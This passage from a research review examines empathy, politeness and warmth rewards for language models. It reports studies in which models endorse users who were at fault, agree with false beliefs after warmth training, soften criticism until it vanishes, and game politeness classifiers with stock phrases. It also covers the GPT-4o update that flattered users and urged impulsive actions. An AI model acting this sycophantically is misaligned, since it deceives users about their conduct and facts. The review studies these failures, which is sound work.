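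Zhang, Xie and colleagues then tested models that other teams had released. They had predicted in writing beforehand that two of these, RLVER's GRPO model and MINT-4B, would endorse at-fault posters who asked for honesty more often than their starting models did. The RLVER model's rate rose by 3.1 points according to one judge and 5.6 according to the other. The rate for MINT-4B, which was trained with a third-party empathy reward, changed by −0.4 and +2.6 points, so the prediction failed. The other five usable models, including RLVER's, all showed an increase according to both judges. Kardia-R1 had the largest increase, from 30% to 64% according to Qwen3.6.

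These comparisons can't identify a cause, because each model differs from its starting point in data, reward and algorithm. Kardia-R1 learned from rubric scores, so validation-seeking users probably don't explain its increase. The controlled experiments are much stronger evidence, but they mainly used one small model and one simulator, and they trained in Chinese but tested on single English replies. A smaller set of runs with Llama-3.1-8B also showed a large increase with 50% validation-seekers. However, one Llama run without any validation-seekers showed a 6-point increase, so the user mix doesn't explain the whole effect. The "at fault" verdicts come from Reddit users who had read only one side of the story.

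### Criteria that change with the conversation

Huang and colleagues proposed a different kind of reward. Their complaint was that existing empathy rewards keep the same priorities throughout a conversation, although someone who first needs reassurance may later need understanding and then practical help. In their system, CARE, a model reads the conversation before each reply and writes a new rubric for it. The rubric has criteria for cognitive, affective and proactive empathy, and the reward is

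$$r = \sum_{d} w_d\, \bar{s}_d, \qquad \sum_d w_d = 1$$

where $\bar{s}_d$ is the reply's average score on the criteria for dimension $d$ and $w_d$ is that dimension's weight for this turn. For a parent who saw a son's withdrawal as a personal failure, CARE gave affective empathy the largest weight, 0.45. For someone with a leaking pipe and an unhelpful brother, the 0.45 went to proactive empathy.

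The model that writes CARE's rubrics was trained on about 1,500 examples and then on 2,800 pairs of replies from which people had picked the one they preferred. This gives CARE a loose link to human judgement, which SAGE's emotion score lacks. On 166 new pairs, the rubrics favoured the human-preferred reply 59.4% of the time and the other reply 29.1% of the time.

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, replacing RLVER's reward with CARE raised the Sentient Benchmark score from 46.5 to 91.4 and the EQ-Bench3 score from 44.2 to 55.9. When the team kept the changing weights but used the same six criteria at every turn, the model scored only 41.6 on the Sentient Benchmark. All three judges rated the CARE model higher than RLVER for depth of insight and lower for warmth, the opposite of what one would expect if it had only learned more markers of sympathy.

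CARE might also limit the drift towards endorsing everyone. It scores each reply before the user responds, so a user's pleasure at being endorsed can't directly raise that reply's reward. But the model that writes the rubric is given only the conversation, as the policy is, so it has no better access to hidden wishes. The human choices it learned from may also favour agreement.

Huang and colleagues did not separate users who were at fault from those who were not, and CARE's high scores on the Sentient Benchmark don't establish whether the model reassures users who were at fault. In 11 of the benchmark's 100 scenarios, the user wants to hear that they bear no blame. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the CARE model averaged 98.85. Even if the other 89 users all finished at 100, those 11 would have to average about 90. Some of them may be blameless, and others may be satisfied with general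 kindness, but a model that regularly told such users what they had done wrong would probably not score so high.

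## Politeness theory as a reward

Politeness gives people ways to tell others what they did wrong without humiliating them. It may also be safer to reward than empathy, because a polite phrase at least partly serves its purpose whatever the speaker feels.

### Face and the weight of a threat

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson published the most influential theory of politeness in 1978 and reissued it as a book in 1987. The theory is based on face, the public self-image that people want others to respect. Positive face is the wish for approval, and negative face is the wish to act without imposition. Many ordinary acts threaten one or the other. Criticism threatens the hearer's positive face, a request threatens the hearer's negative face, and an apology threatens the speaker's positive face.

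Brown and Levinson describe five ways to handle a face-threatening act, from the most direct to the most cautious. Suppose the woman who missed the care home's call wants somebody else to ring back:

| Strategy | What she might say |
|---|---|
| Bald on record | "Ring the care home for me tonight." |
| Positive politeness | "You're so good with people. Ring the care home for me tonight?" |
| Negative politeness | "I'm so sorry to ask, but could you possibly ring the care home for me tonight?" |
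| Off record | "I don't think I can face the care home tonight." |
| Avoiding the act | Nothing |

In positive politeness, a speaker making a request appeals to closeness or approval. In negative politeness, the speaker acknowledges the imposition and makes the request easier to refuse. With an off-record remark, the speaker can deny having asked for anything.

The choice depends on how serious the threat is. Brown and Levinson express the weight $W$ of an act $x$ by a speaker $S$ towards a hearer $H$ as a sum:

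$$W_x = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R_x$$

$D$ is the social distance between the two people, $P$ is the hearer's power over the speaker, and $R$ is the size of the imposition in their culture. The heavier the threat, the more cautious the strategy should be.

Suppose each term runs from 1 to 5, and the woman asks a neighbour she barely knows. The distance is 4, the neighbour's power over her is 2 and the imposition is 4, so the weight is 10. The negative-politeness version suits that request well. If she says the same words to her brother, the distance is 1, his power over her is 1, and the imposition is only 2 because the man in the care home is his father too. The weight is now 4. "I'm so sorry to ask, but could you possibly" implies a distance that isn't there, and he may well hear it as sarcasm about the calls he has never made.

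Whether an act counts as an attack on someone's face depends on obligations as well as closeness. *Keeping Up Appearances* (Dutt, Joshi and Rosé, 2020) gives the example of a teacher who assigns homework. The students may be reluctant, but the assignment doesn't count as an attack on their negative face because the teacher has a right to give it.

### From the theory to a classifier

A classifier that reads only the request must give the neighbour's version and the brother's version the same score. Many such classifiers use data from *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013). The data include 4,353 requests between Wikipedia editors and 6,604 from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Each request had two sentences and ended in a question mark. Five crowdworkers in the United States rated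 each one on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite", as if a co-worker had emailed it to them.

That instruction made the ratings comparable, but it also held distance and power, two of the three terms in Brown and Levinson's formula, roughly constant. A classifier trained on these ratings therefore can't learn the effect of either one.

The raters agreed much more often about the most and least polite requests than about those in between. On Wikipedia, all five raters put 62% of the requests in the least polite quarter on the same side of the scale, and 51% of those in the most polite quarter, but only 8% and 3% of those in the two middle quarters. On Stack Exchange, the figures were 37% and 46% for the extreme quarters and 4% and 6% for the middle ones. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues therefore trained and tested their classifiers only on the top and bottom quarters.

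On those requests, the best classifier was right 83.8% of the time for Wikipedia and 78.2% for Stack Exchange. The average of three new human ratings matched the original label 86.7% and 80.9% of the time. A classifier trained on Wikipedia and tested on Stack Exchange was right only 67.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Within each site, the classifier was nearly as accurate as the human raters, but a policy's replies would often fall in the middle of the scale, where the raters seldom agreed and nobody tested the classifier.

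The politeness of a marker depends on its context. The average request scores 0, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Requests that express gratitude average 0.87, and those with an apology average 0.36. Requests with "please" in the middle of a sentence average 0.49, but those with "please" at the start average −0.30, presumably because it introduces a command. Requests with "could you" or "would you" score well above those with "can you" or "will you".

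Some evidence for the score also comes from outside the ratings. Brown and Levinson's theory predicts that people with more power will take less trouble to be polite. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that polite Wikipedia editors were more likely to win elections to positions of authority and became less polite once elected. Cronbach and Meehl would count this as a successful prediction in the network around the construct. The finding supports using the score to describe how people on such sites make requests, but judging a chatbot's answers is a very different use.

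### Labelling the threat instead of the wording

Dutt and colleagues argue that politeness classifiers learn mainly overt markers and miss the indirect ways in which people attack or protect face. They labelled the face acts themselves. An act can raise or threaten the positive or negative face of the speaker or the hearer, which gives eight possibilities. In 296 conversations, one crowdworker tried to persuade another to donate to a charity. A refusal asserted the speaker's own negative face, and a doubt about the charity threatened the persuader's positive face, even if neither contained a rude word. After five revisions of the instructions, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.85. The team's best model had an F1 score of about 0.6. (F1 combines how many of a model's labels are right with how many true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.)

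Soubki, Choi and Rambow (2024) argue in *Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness* that a face threat lies in what the speaker intends to communicate. Wording only softens or sharpens the threat, so it is a poor guide to it. In one of their examples, an editor asks why a category has a different name from the others. In another, an editor answers a colleague's question with "Why request a second GA, 3 days after the first one failed?" (a GA is a quality review of an article). Both questions impose on the hearer by obliging them to reply, but the second also rejects what the colleague had asked and comes across as ruder.

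Soubki and colleagues labelled 1,850 sentences, and their two annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.69 on the 100 they both read. The tagger worked best when given the four preceding utterances, as expected if intent depends on the conversation. It detected thanks and similar acts well (F1 of 0.80) but almost never detected speakers asserting their own freedom (F1 of 0.04). A reward based on this tagger would miss some kinds of face act.

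Dutt and colleagues count a compliment as raising the hearer's positive face. But Soubki and colleagues, following Brown and Levinson, count it as an imposition, because someone who praises a stranger's smile assumes that the stranger wants to hear it. The first scheme would reward a chatbot for complimenting its users, while the second could penalise it for doing so.

### A politeness classifier as the reward

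Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, were early to use a politeness classifier as a reward. They trained a new classifier on the Wikipedia and Stack Exchange requests, then used it to train a small dialogue model that wrote the next line in film scripts. This system, Polite-RL, minimises a loss with two parts:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{ML}} + \beta L_{\mathrm{RL}}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{RL}} = -(R - 0.5)\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

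The first part, $L_{\mathrm{ML}}$, falls as the model gives more probability to the line that came next in the script. In the second, $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is a reply sampled from the model, and $R$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is polite. The second part makes a reply more likely if $R$ is above 0.5 and less likely if it is below, and has no effect at exactly 0.5. The weight $\beta$ was 2. The classifier's input does not include $x$, so a reply gets the same reward in any conversation, though $L_{\mathrm{ML}}$ keeps the model close to the lines that people wrote for each conversation.

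For comparison, Niu and Bansal built Fusion, which blends the dialogue model with a language model trained on polite lines, and the label model, which takes the desired level of politeness as an input. They also built a system that always replies with one of ten stock phrases, such as "thanks." or "no problem." Two crowdworkers rated each reply to 300 conversations for politeness and for quality, meaning relevance and coherence.

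| System | Classifier's score (0–1) | Human politeness rating (1–5) | Human quality rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained for politeness | 0.49 | 3.11 | 3.42 |
| Polite-RL | 0.61 | 3.50 | 3.54 |
| Fusion | 0.61 | 3.23 | 3.05 |
| Label model | 0.72 | 3.63 | 3.39 |
| Ten stock phrases | 0.93 | 3.66 | 2.99 |

Raters found Polite-RL's replies significantly more polite and no worse in quality, but the optimisation was mild. The average score rose only to 0.61. The ten stock phrases would have earned 0.93, and a stronger optimiser might have found them. Niu and Bansal also tried a version that gave a positive reward only when a sampled reply was more polite than the model's default reply. This version produced worse replies, and they suspected that the approach drives a model towards a few generic, very polite ones.

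Polite-RL and Fusion also got the same classifier score, but people rated Polite-RL as more polite, possibly because its replies fit the conversation better, which the classifier couldn't measure.

Niu and Bansal measured how strongly each word in a sampled reply influenced the classifier, to see which words earned the reward. In three examples, the influential words were "smart", "sir" and two instances of "sorry". These are recognisable politeness markers, but the classifier scored some ordinary film dialogue oddly. It gave "they were in a car accident" a politeness score of 0.10, and gave a question about who owned a flask 0.03, even though the question opened with "excuse me". The trained model also had problems with context. Its reply to a line describing a man's awkward smile included "your lips are so beautiful", addressed to the other speaker.

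### Later systems

Some later work tried to fit politeness to the user. *PoliSe* (Firdaus, Ekbal and Bhattacharyya, 2022) used reinforcement learning to turn neutral customer-service replies into polite ones that suited the customer's sentiment. *GenPADS* (Mishra, Firdaus and Ekbal, 2023) trained a classifier with four grades of politeness and impoliteness on task-oriented conversations, combined it with two politeness rewards, and reported better results than two baselines in tests with seven simulated users. The customer's sentiment is useful context that Polite-RL's reward lacked, but it is not the same as distance or power.

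Developers can also make a system polite without using a reward. *Can You be More Social?* (2020) describes an agent that answers drivers' questions and takes the desired politeness as an input feature. Crowdworkers found the enhanced reply more polite in 44% of comparisons and the ordinary reply more polite in 13%.

Politeness can also increase when it is not part of the reward. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) trained chatbots with a reward that combined positive sentiment, laughter, questions, longer conversations and a few similar signals. The chatbots became more polite and cheerful, and the researchers then measured their politeness by counting phrases such as "please", "thanks" and "I'm sorry".

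General-purpose preference training may also reward politeness, even if the developer never chose or validated a measure of it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that such training favours answers that please the user over well-grounded ones. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) includes politeness among the features it examines in reward models.

### Whether face is universal

Brown and Levinson claimed that people everywhere have positive and negative face, although what threatens it varies between cultures. The best-known objections are based on Japanese. The linguists Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide argued in the late 1980s that politeness in Japanese depends heavily on acknowledging one's place in a group, whereas negative face puts the individual's freedom first. Japanese speakers have to choose between plain and polite verb forms even when a remark threatens nobody's face, such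 as saying that today is Saturday.

Defenders reply that the formula already allows for this. If the hearer has much more power than the speaker, $W$ is high even when the imposition is close to zero, and using the plain form would itself threaten the hearer's face. This reply accounts for the verb forms, but if every breach of etiquette counts as a threat to face, it is hard to say what observation could show that face is not universal.

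The ranking of strategies is also open to question, because indirect requests are not polite everywhere. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) describes an early system called POLLy, which used Brown and Levinson's strategies to generate polite speech for language learners. According to the paper, POLLy's indirect phrasings sometimes seemed rude in certain cultural settings.

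In their own experiment, Mehta and colleagues gave five language models 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, ranging from polite to rude, and scored the quality of the answers from 0 to 1. Averaged over the models, plain commands worked best in English (0.63, against 0.60 for both kinds of polite prompt), and negative politeness worked best in Hindi (0.55). In Spanish, all five models did best with blunt, challenging prompts, which averaged 0.59, compared with 0.50 for positive politeness.

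These results concern how models respond to a user's tone, so they don't show what Hindi or Spanish speakers consider polite. The scoring is also doubtful outside English, since it includes a reading-ease formula designed for English text. The categories are debatable because the example of positive politeness begins "Could you please help me understand", which Brown and Levinson would class as negative politeness because it is indirect. The study still gives developers a reason to recheck a politeness measure in each language, especially if its raters all lived in the United States.

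### How people and models use the strategies

Even in English, models and people differ in how they are polite. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) used scenarios in which someone asks a speaker for feedback on, for example, a presentation. Each scenario specifies the speaker's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and whether the speaker wants to be informative, kind, or both.

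When choosing from only eight phrases, such as "It was bad" and "It wasn't terrible", larger models behaved much like people. GPT-4o's choices had a rank correlation of 0.75 with human choices, compared with 0.11 for a model with 8 billion parameters. Models sometimes softened a poor verdict even when the speaker's only goal was to inform. However, when no goal was stated, GPT-4o answered almost exactly as it did when told to be informative.

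Zhao and Hawkins then had 156 people and three models write their own feedback. As people's opinion of the performance improved, they hedged less and turned to compliments and enthusiasm. The models kept hedging even when the speaker had loved the performance. Yet human evaluators preferred the models' feedback in 66% of comparisons, and the margin was widest when the goal was to be informative. The preferred and rejected replies used a similar mix of strategies, so the hedging doesn't explain the preference. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that some evaluators ignored the stated goal and picked whatever sounded nicer.

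If so, a reward learned from such choices would favour niceness over fit. Zhao and Hawkins also warn that people might take hedged praise for disapproval, but they did not test how recipients would interpret it.

### Too much deference

Politeness consists partly of its markers, so a chatbot that writes "thank you" has thanked the user, though it can write "I understand" without understanding anything. If politeness means how polite a reply sounds to an onlooker, the human ratings of Polite-RL suggest that it remains valid as a reward under at least mild optimisation.

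Brown and Levinson's theory sets a higher standard, since it asks whether the strategy suits the weight of the threat. Let $m$ be the amount of politeness in a message, on the same scale as $W$, and suppose the recipient is happiest when they match:

$$\text{fit} = -(m - W)^2$$

The neighbour's request has a $W$ of 10 and the brother's a $W$ of 4. A classifier whose score rises with $m$ would push both messages to 10 or beyond, so the brother's would overshoot its $W$ by at least 6. Rewarding how closely $m$ fits $W$ would help, but a policy that couldn't tell the two relationships apart would still do best on average at $m = 7$, which is too curt for the neighbour and too formal for the brother.

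Niu and Bansal recognized that a politeness reward could make a model too polite. They point out that a system asked for its name should give it, without thanking the user for asking and begging permission to state its "humble name". Partly for this reason, they added the reward to ordinary training, so that the model would be as polite as the context naturally allowed. Their ratings don't show whether any replies were too deferential, since the politeness scale ran only from rude to polite.

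Rewarding politeness can also harm a model in ways that a politeness score would not show. In the CHERRL experiments, the bonus for polite or reassuring closings eliminated most of the model's improvement in health answers, although the closings may have been polite.

A chatbot's relationship with its user is also unclear, and so it is unclear what $D$ and $P$ should be. Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues (2024), in *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios*, report an objection that "face" is too strong a concept for dealings with computers. They think this objection may hold for websites but less so for social robots. In their study, 24 students sat beside a customer served by a robot waiter. The students generally disliked a rude robot, but considered its rudeness more justified if the customer had been rude first. The same words could therefore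 seem more or less acceptable depending on what came before.

The objection is stronger for the chatbot's face than for the user's, because a chatbot can offend or impose on a user. An apology between people lowers the speaker's standing somewhat, which is part of why it conveys respect. A chatbot has no obvious standing to lose, so its apologies may convey less respect.

### Criticism softened until it disappears

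Off-record remarks are the most serious test for a politeness reward, because they protect face by leaving the hearer to work out the message. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite accusations and recommendations from Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify hidden enemies. Two researchers then judged whether each rewrite kept the original meaning. Both judged that it did for 92% of the rewrites that used negative politeness, 85% of those that used positive politeness, and only 8% of the off-record ones. One off-record rewrite turned an accusation that a player was protecting a partner into a remark about leaving others to decide what "that pattern" usually means.

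Each of these strategies had only 13 items, so 8% is a single rewrite. The researchers also had poor agreement about meaning (kappa = 0.14), and one reported far more losses than the other. The exact rate is therefore uncertain. But the high figures for the other two strategies suggest that a writer can soften a criticism considerably before it stops being a criticism.

An LLM judge may not detect when that happens. Li and colleagues tested their judge on feedback from Zhao and Hawkins' study, where human annotators had known the speaker's true opinion. "It was interesting" counts as off-record criticism if the speaker privately gave the performance zero hearts out of three. The judge received only the words, and it identified all 31 blunt remarks but only 1 of the 14 off-record ones. A judge used as a reward would face the same problem, and could credit kind wording without being able to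 tell that a criticism had been left out.

Simulated recipients might not help much either. When Li and colleagues made a player's messages politer or blunter, the other agents' trust in that player, on a ten-point scale, changed by at most 0.01 points more than it did in replays without rewriting. It made no difference whether the player was warmer towards agents it trusted or agents it distrusted. All the agents ran on one DeepSeek model in one game, and other models may be more sensitive. But a simulated user that reacted like these agents would give a policy almost no reward for learning when politeness fits.

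Models don't soften everything. In ordinary play, the same agents made 88% of their face-threatening remarks baldly, perhaps because the game calls for open accusations. The risk is greater where the reward comes from someone who enjoys good news, and there it overlaps with social sycophancy, in which a model protects the user's face instead of answering honestly. A developer could measure how much criticism is lost by having a model give feedback on work of known quality and asking the recipients how good they now think the work is. If their estimates rose during training while the work stayed the same, the politeness score would be rising because the feedback no longer conveyed the criticism.

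## Warmth training, accuracy and agreement

Warmth raises the same problem as politeness, because people who want to seem warm often soften bad news or leave it out. If language models learned this habit from human writing, training them to be warmer could make them more likely to agree with users who are wrong. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in five models.

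### How the models became warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent. The definition comes from the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology that treats warmth as a basic dimension of how people judge whether others mean to help or harm. Because the definition depends on the user's impression, a reply can be warm without any feeling or understanding behind it.

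For the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of the chatbot's replies. They told GPT-4o to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend" by expressing empathy, validating feelings, saying "we" and using contractions, while leaving every fact unchanged. They compared 50 rewrites with the originals as a check, then trained Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o to imitate the rewrites.

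To measure the result, they used SocioT Warmth, a score based on GPT-2. It compares how likely a text is after openings such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said":

$$W(x) = \log P(x \mid \text{warm opening}) - \log P(x \mid \text{cold opening})$$

If GPT-2 assigns a reply twice the probability after the warm opening, the reply scores log 2, or about 0.69. Warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models as they were after the second pass. Human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer than those of the original models.

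The second check matters because SocioT may be a poor measure of related qualities. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate the empathy of different replies to the same question. SocioT scores matched people's judgments of which of two replies was more empathic only 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. Warmth and empathy are different constructs, but a score that is usually higher for the less empathic reply would be a poor reward for a supportive chatbot.

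Ibrahim and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example replies. They did not use SocioT or any other score as a reward. Their experiment tests whether imitating replies rewritten to be warm, supposedly with the facts intact, changes what a model says about facts. It can't show reward hacking, or how far a policy would go if it were rewarded for warmth. Reinforcement learning would have let the models find whatever raised a warmth score, including tricks that weren't in the rewritten replies.

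### More errors, especially for sad users

The test questions came from four sets: trivia (TriviaQA), common falsehoods (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories (Disinfo) and medicine (MedQA). An LLM judge marked an answer wrong only if it gave the listed wrong answer or contradicted the right one, so an answer that was merely kind and vague should not have counted as an error. In the preprint, the judge agreed with one human grader on 90% of answers and with another on 86%.

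The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks. Warmth training raised them by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, below the 10 to 30 points in the abstract. The larger figures come from the more affected models and the harder conditions, in which the researchers added a personal remark or a false belief to the question.

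Sadness had the largest effect of any remark. When users said something like "I'm feeling down about everything lately", the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When they expressed admiration for the model, it shrank to 5.24. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. The preprint's breakdown by model shows how uneven the pattern is:

| Model | Plain question | With sadness | With a false belief | With both |
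|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The figures are percentage points of accuracy lost through warm training. When the user was sad, the loss was larger in three models and smaller in the other two, including GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five. So the average doesn't reliably predict how any particular warm model will respond to a sad user.

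### Whether warmth brought agreement with it

A warmth score would have good discriminant evidence if raising it left agreement and accuracy roughly unchanged. Ibrahim and colleagues predicted that raising warmth would change them, because warm phrasing and a reluctance to contradict tend to go together in human writing.

The results support this only in part. When users stated a false belief, warm models had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals. But in the preprint's analysis, the gap was already 7.6 points when users stated no belief and so gave the model nothing to agree with. That leaves about 3.4 points that a greater tendency to adopt the user's belief could explain. Sycophancy doesn't explain the mistake in one warm GPT-4o reply, which named World War II as the deadliest war without American involvement, then added that the United States had played a significant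 role in it.

Some of the overlap between warmth and agreement was also built into the training data. The rewriting instructions asked for validation of feelings, so the models learned a form of warmth that already included one kind of affirmation. The instructions did not ask for validation of beliefs, so a model that agrees that the Earth is flat has generalized from affirming feelings to affirming beliefs. Training a model on rewrites that are friendly but validate nothing would show how much of the effect depends on validating feelings.

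*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes that making a model warmer can also make it more compliant because the two qualities overlap in its internal activations. Researchers can represent each quality as a direction in those activations. If the directions for warmth and compliance meet at an angle θ, moving the model a distance δ towards warmth also moves it δ cos θ towards compliance. At 60 degrees, the model would move half as far towards compliance as towards warmth. The measured overlap was high in Llama-3.1-8B but low in the Mistral and Qwen models before any fine-tuning, so the mechanism may not apply widely. Compliance in this paper also means carrying out harmful requests. The warm models that Ibrahim's team trained refused such requests about as often as the originals, so this mechanism would not account for their errors.

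### Rival explanations

The warm models did about as well as before on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. This suggests that fine-tuning did not generally damage the models. Their replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877 before, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

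Refusals could have distorted the comparison, because the researchers excluded them on every task but Disinfo. According to the preprint, the original Llama-70B refused to answer medical questions 633 times and the warm version only 50 times. If the original refused the hardest questions, the warm version would score worse because it answered them. GPT-4o's refusals on medical questions barely changed, from 40 to 35, so refusals can't explain its drop in accuracy on that task.

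The most informative control was cold training, in which Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and neutral. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. According to the preprint, the cold replies were made by removing warmth from the warm ones, so any factual mistakes introduced in the warm rewriting would probably have remained in the cold data. Such mistakes are therefore an unlikely cause of the warm models' errors. The control is weaker for GPT-4o, which needed a lower learning rate for cold training. The cold replies were also concise as well as unfriendly, so concision may explain some of the difference between the warm and cold models.

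Telling the models to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training them to be. In the preprint, a warm system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message) lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy on plain questions by 4.1 points but raised Llama-70B's by 4.4.

None of these controls used ChatGPT's original replies, a condition that Shi and colleagues added. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size and fine-tuned three small models on either the original replies or warm rewrites. On the three tests used in both studies (TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA), accuracy averaged across tests and models fell by 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 points with the warm ones. They conclude that the main cause was a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, rather than warmth.

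This objection is serious for small models but less convincing for large ones, because cold training on the same kind of conversations left Qwen-32B and Llama-70B about as accurate as before or more so. Llama-8B, the smallest model in the earlier study, was the only one to lose general knowledge, and it had no cold version for comparison. Small models may forget facts after any training of this kind, while larger ones lose accuracy mainly when the new style is warm.

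We can also learn little about agreement from the objection, because the three small models had almost no room to become more sycophantic. Before training, they gave the non-sycophantic answer on Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test only 4% to 6% of the time.

### Social sycophancy

Questions with known answers cover only part of what users ask. Nobody can look up whether the woman who missed the care home's call is a bad daughter. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, define social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face. They measure four forms of it:

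| Form | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Validation | Affirms the user's feelings or perspective |
| Indirectness | Hedges instead of giving clear guidance |
| Framing | Accepts the user's assumptions without question |
| Moral | Sides with whichever party to a conflict is asking |

For the first three, GPT-4o labels each reply as showing the behaviour (1) or not (0), and the score is the difference between the model's rate and a human rate:

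$$S = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big(s_{\text{model}}(p) - s_{\text{human}}(p)\big)$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts. On 3,027 requests for advice, 11 models validated the user in 72% of replies on average and people in 22%, which gives a score of 0.50. The models were indirect in 84% of replies and people in 21%, and they accepted the user's framing in 88% against 60%. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault, the models preserved face 46 points more often than people did. A third set of 3,777 statements contained doubtful assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", and the models left 86% of them unchallenged. The labels themselves are fairly dependable, since GPT-4o matched the majority of three annotators at least 83% of the time.

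The interpretation is less certain. A reply that validates someone's feelings counts toward the validation score even if it also tells them they were wrong, so part of the 50-point gap may be warmth. The human figures for the at-fault posts come from top-voted comments on a forum where bluntness is normal, so a model could be kinder than those commenters without being sycophantic.

The moral measure avoids this problem because the model gives only a verdict. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers were judged not to be at fault and had GPT-4o retell each conflict from the other party's side. On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of pairs, ranging from 15% for Claude and Gemini to 68% for Llama-8B. A model with consistent standards should clear both only if it classifies neither as having done anything wrong, but the two permitted answers can't distinguish that verdict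 from siding with both.

In a short student project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) found that 52% of the retellings had lost important details. If a retelling omits the worst thing a person did, clearing that person may be reasonable. When only faithful retellings were used, the measured rate of moral sycophancy fell by 13 points but remained substantial.

Sycophancy may not be a single construct either. GPT-4o scored high on these measures and Gemini scored lowest, but an earlier study that tested agreement with stated beliefs found the reverse. If sycophancy is more than one construct, a developer who checks only whether a model repeats factual errors could miss its tendency to take the user's side in a quarrel.

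Training on human choices may encourage these habits. In preference datasets, 38% of the preferred replies to requests for advice were validating, compared with 33% of the rejected ones, and 58% of the preferred replies were indirect, compared with 54% of the rejected ones. The differences are small, but a reward model trained on such choices could learn them, and optimisation could then enlarge them.

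### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to ChatGPT shows how this can happen outside an experiment. OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI explained that the update was meant to improve the model's default personality but gave too much weight to short-term feedback. The resulting replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

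In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Besides flattering users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

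Several checks failed to detect the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the model because the users had responded well. The user trials measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because the reward and the trials shared this method, a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to do well in the trials.

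User ratings have an advantage over most of the empathy rewards because they come from the people who received the replies. They may measure fairly well whether someone liked a reply at the time, but the trouble came from treating them as a measure of whether the reply served that person well. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that short-term approval leads models to fail to separate emotional support from endorsement of what the user believes or plans to do.

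OpenAI, the company responsible, wrote its diagnosis within days and described it as an early assessment. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed without a version of the model trained on everything except those ratings. Warmth itself was not the reward, so the case is better evidence about optimising for approval than for warmth.

### Training for both

Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm will make it less accurate. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They tested neither idea.

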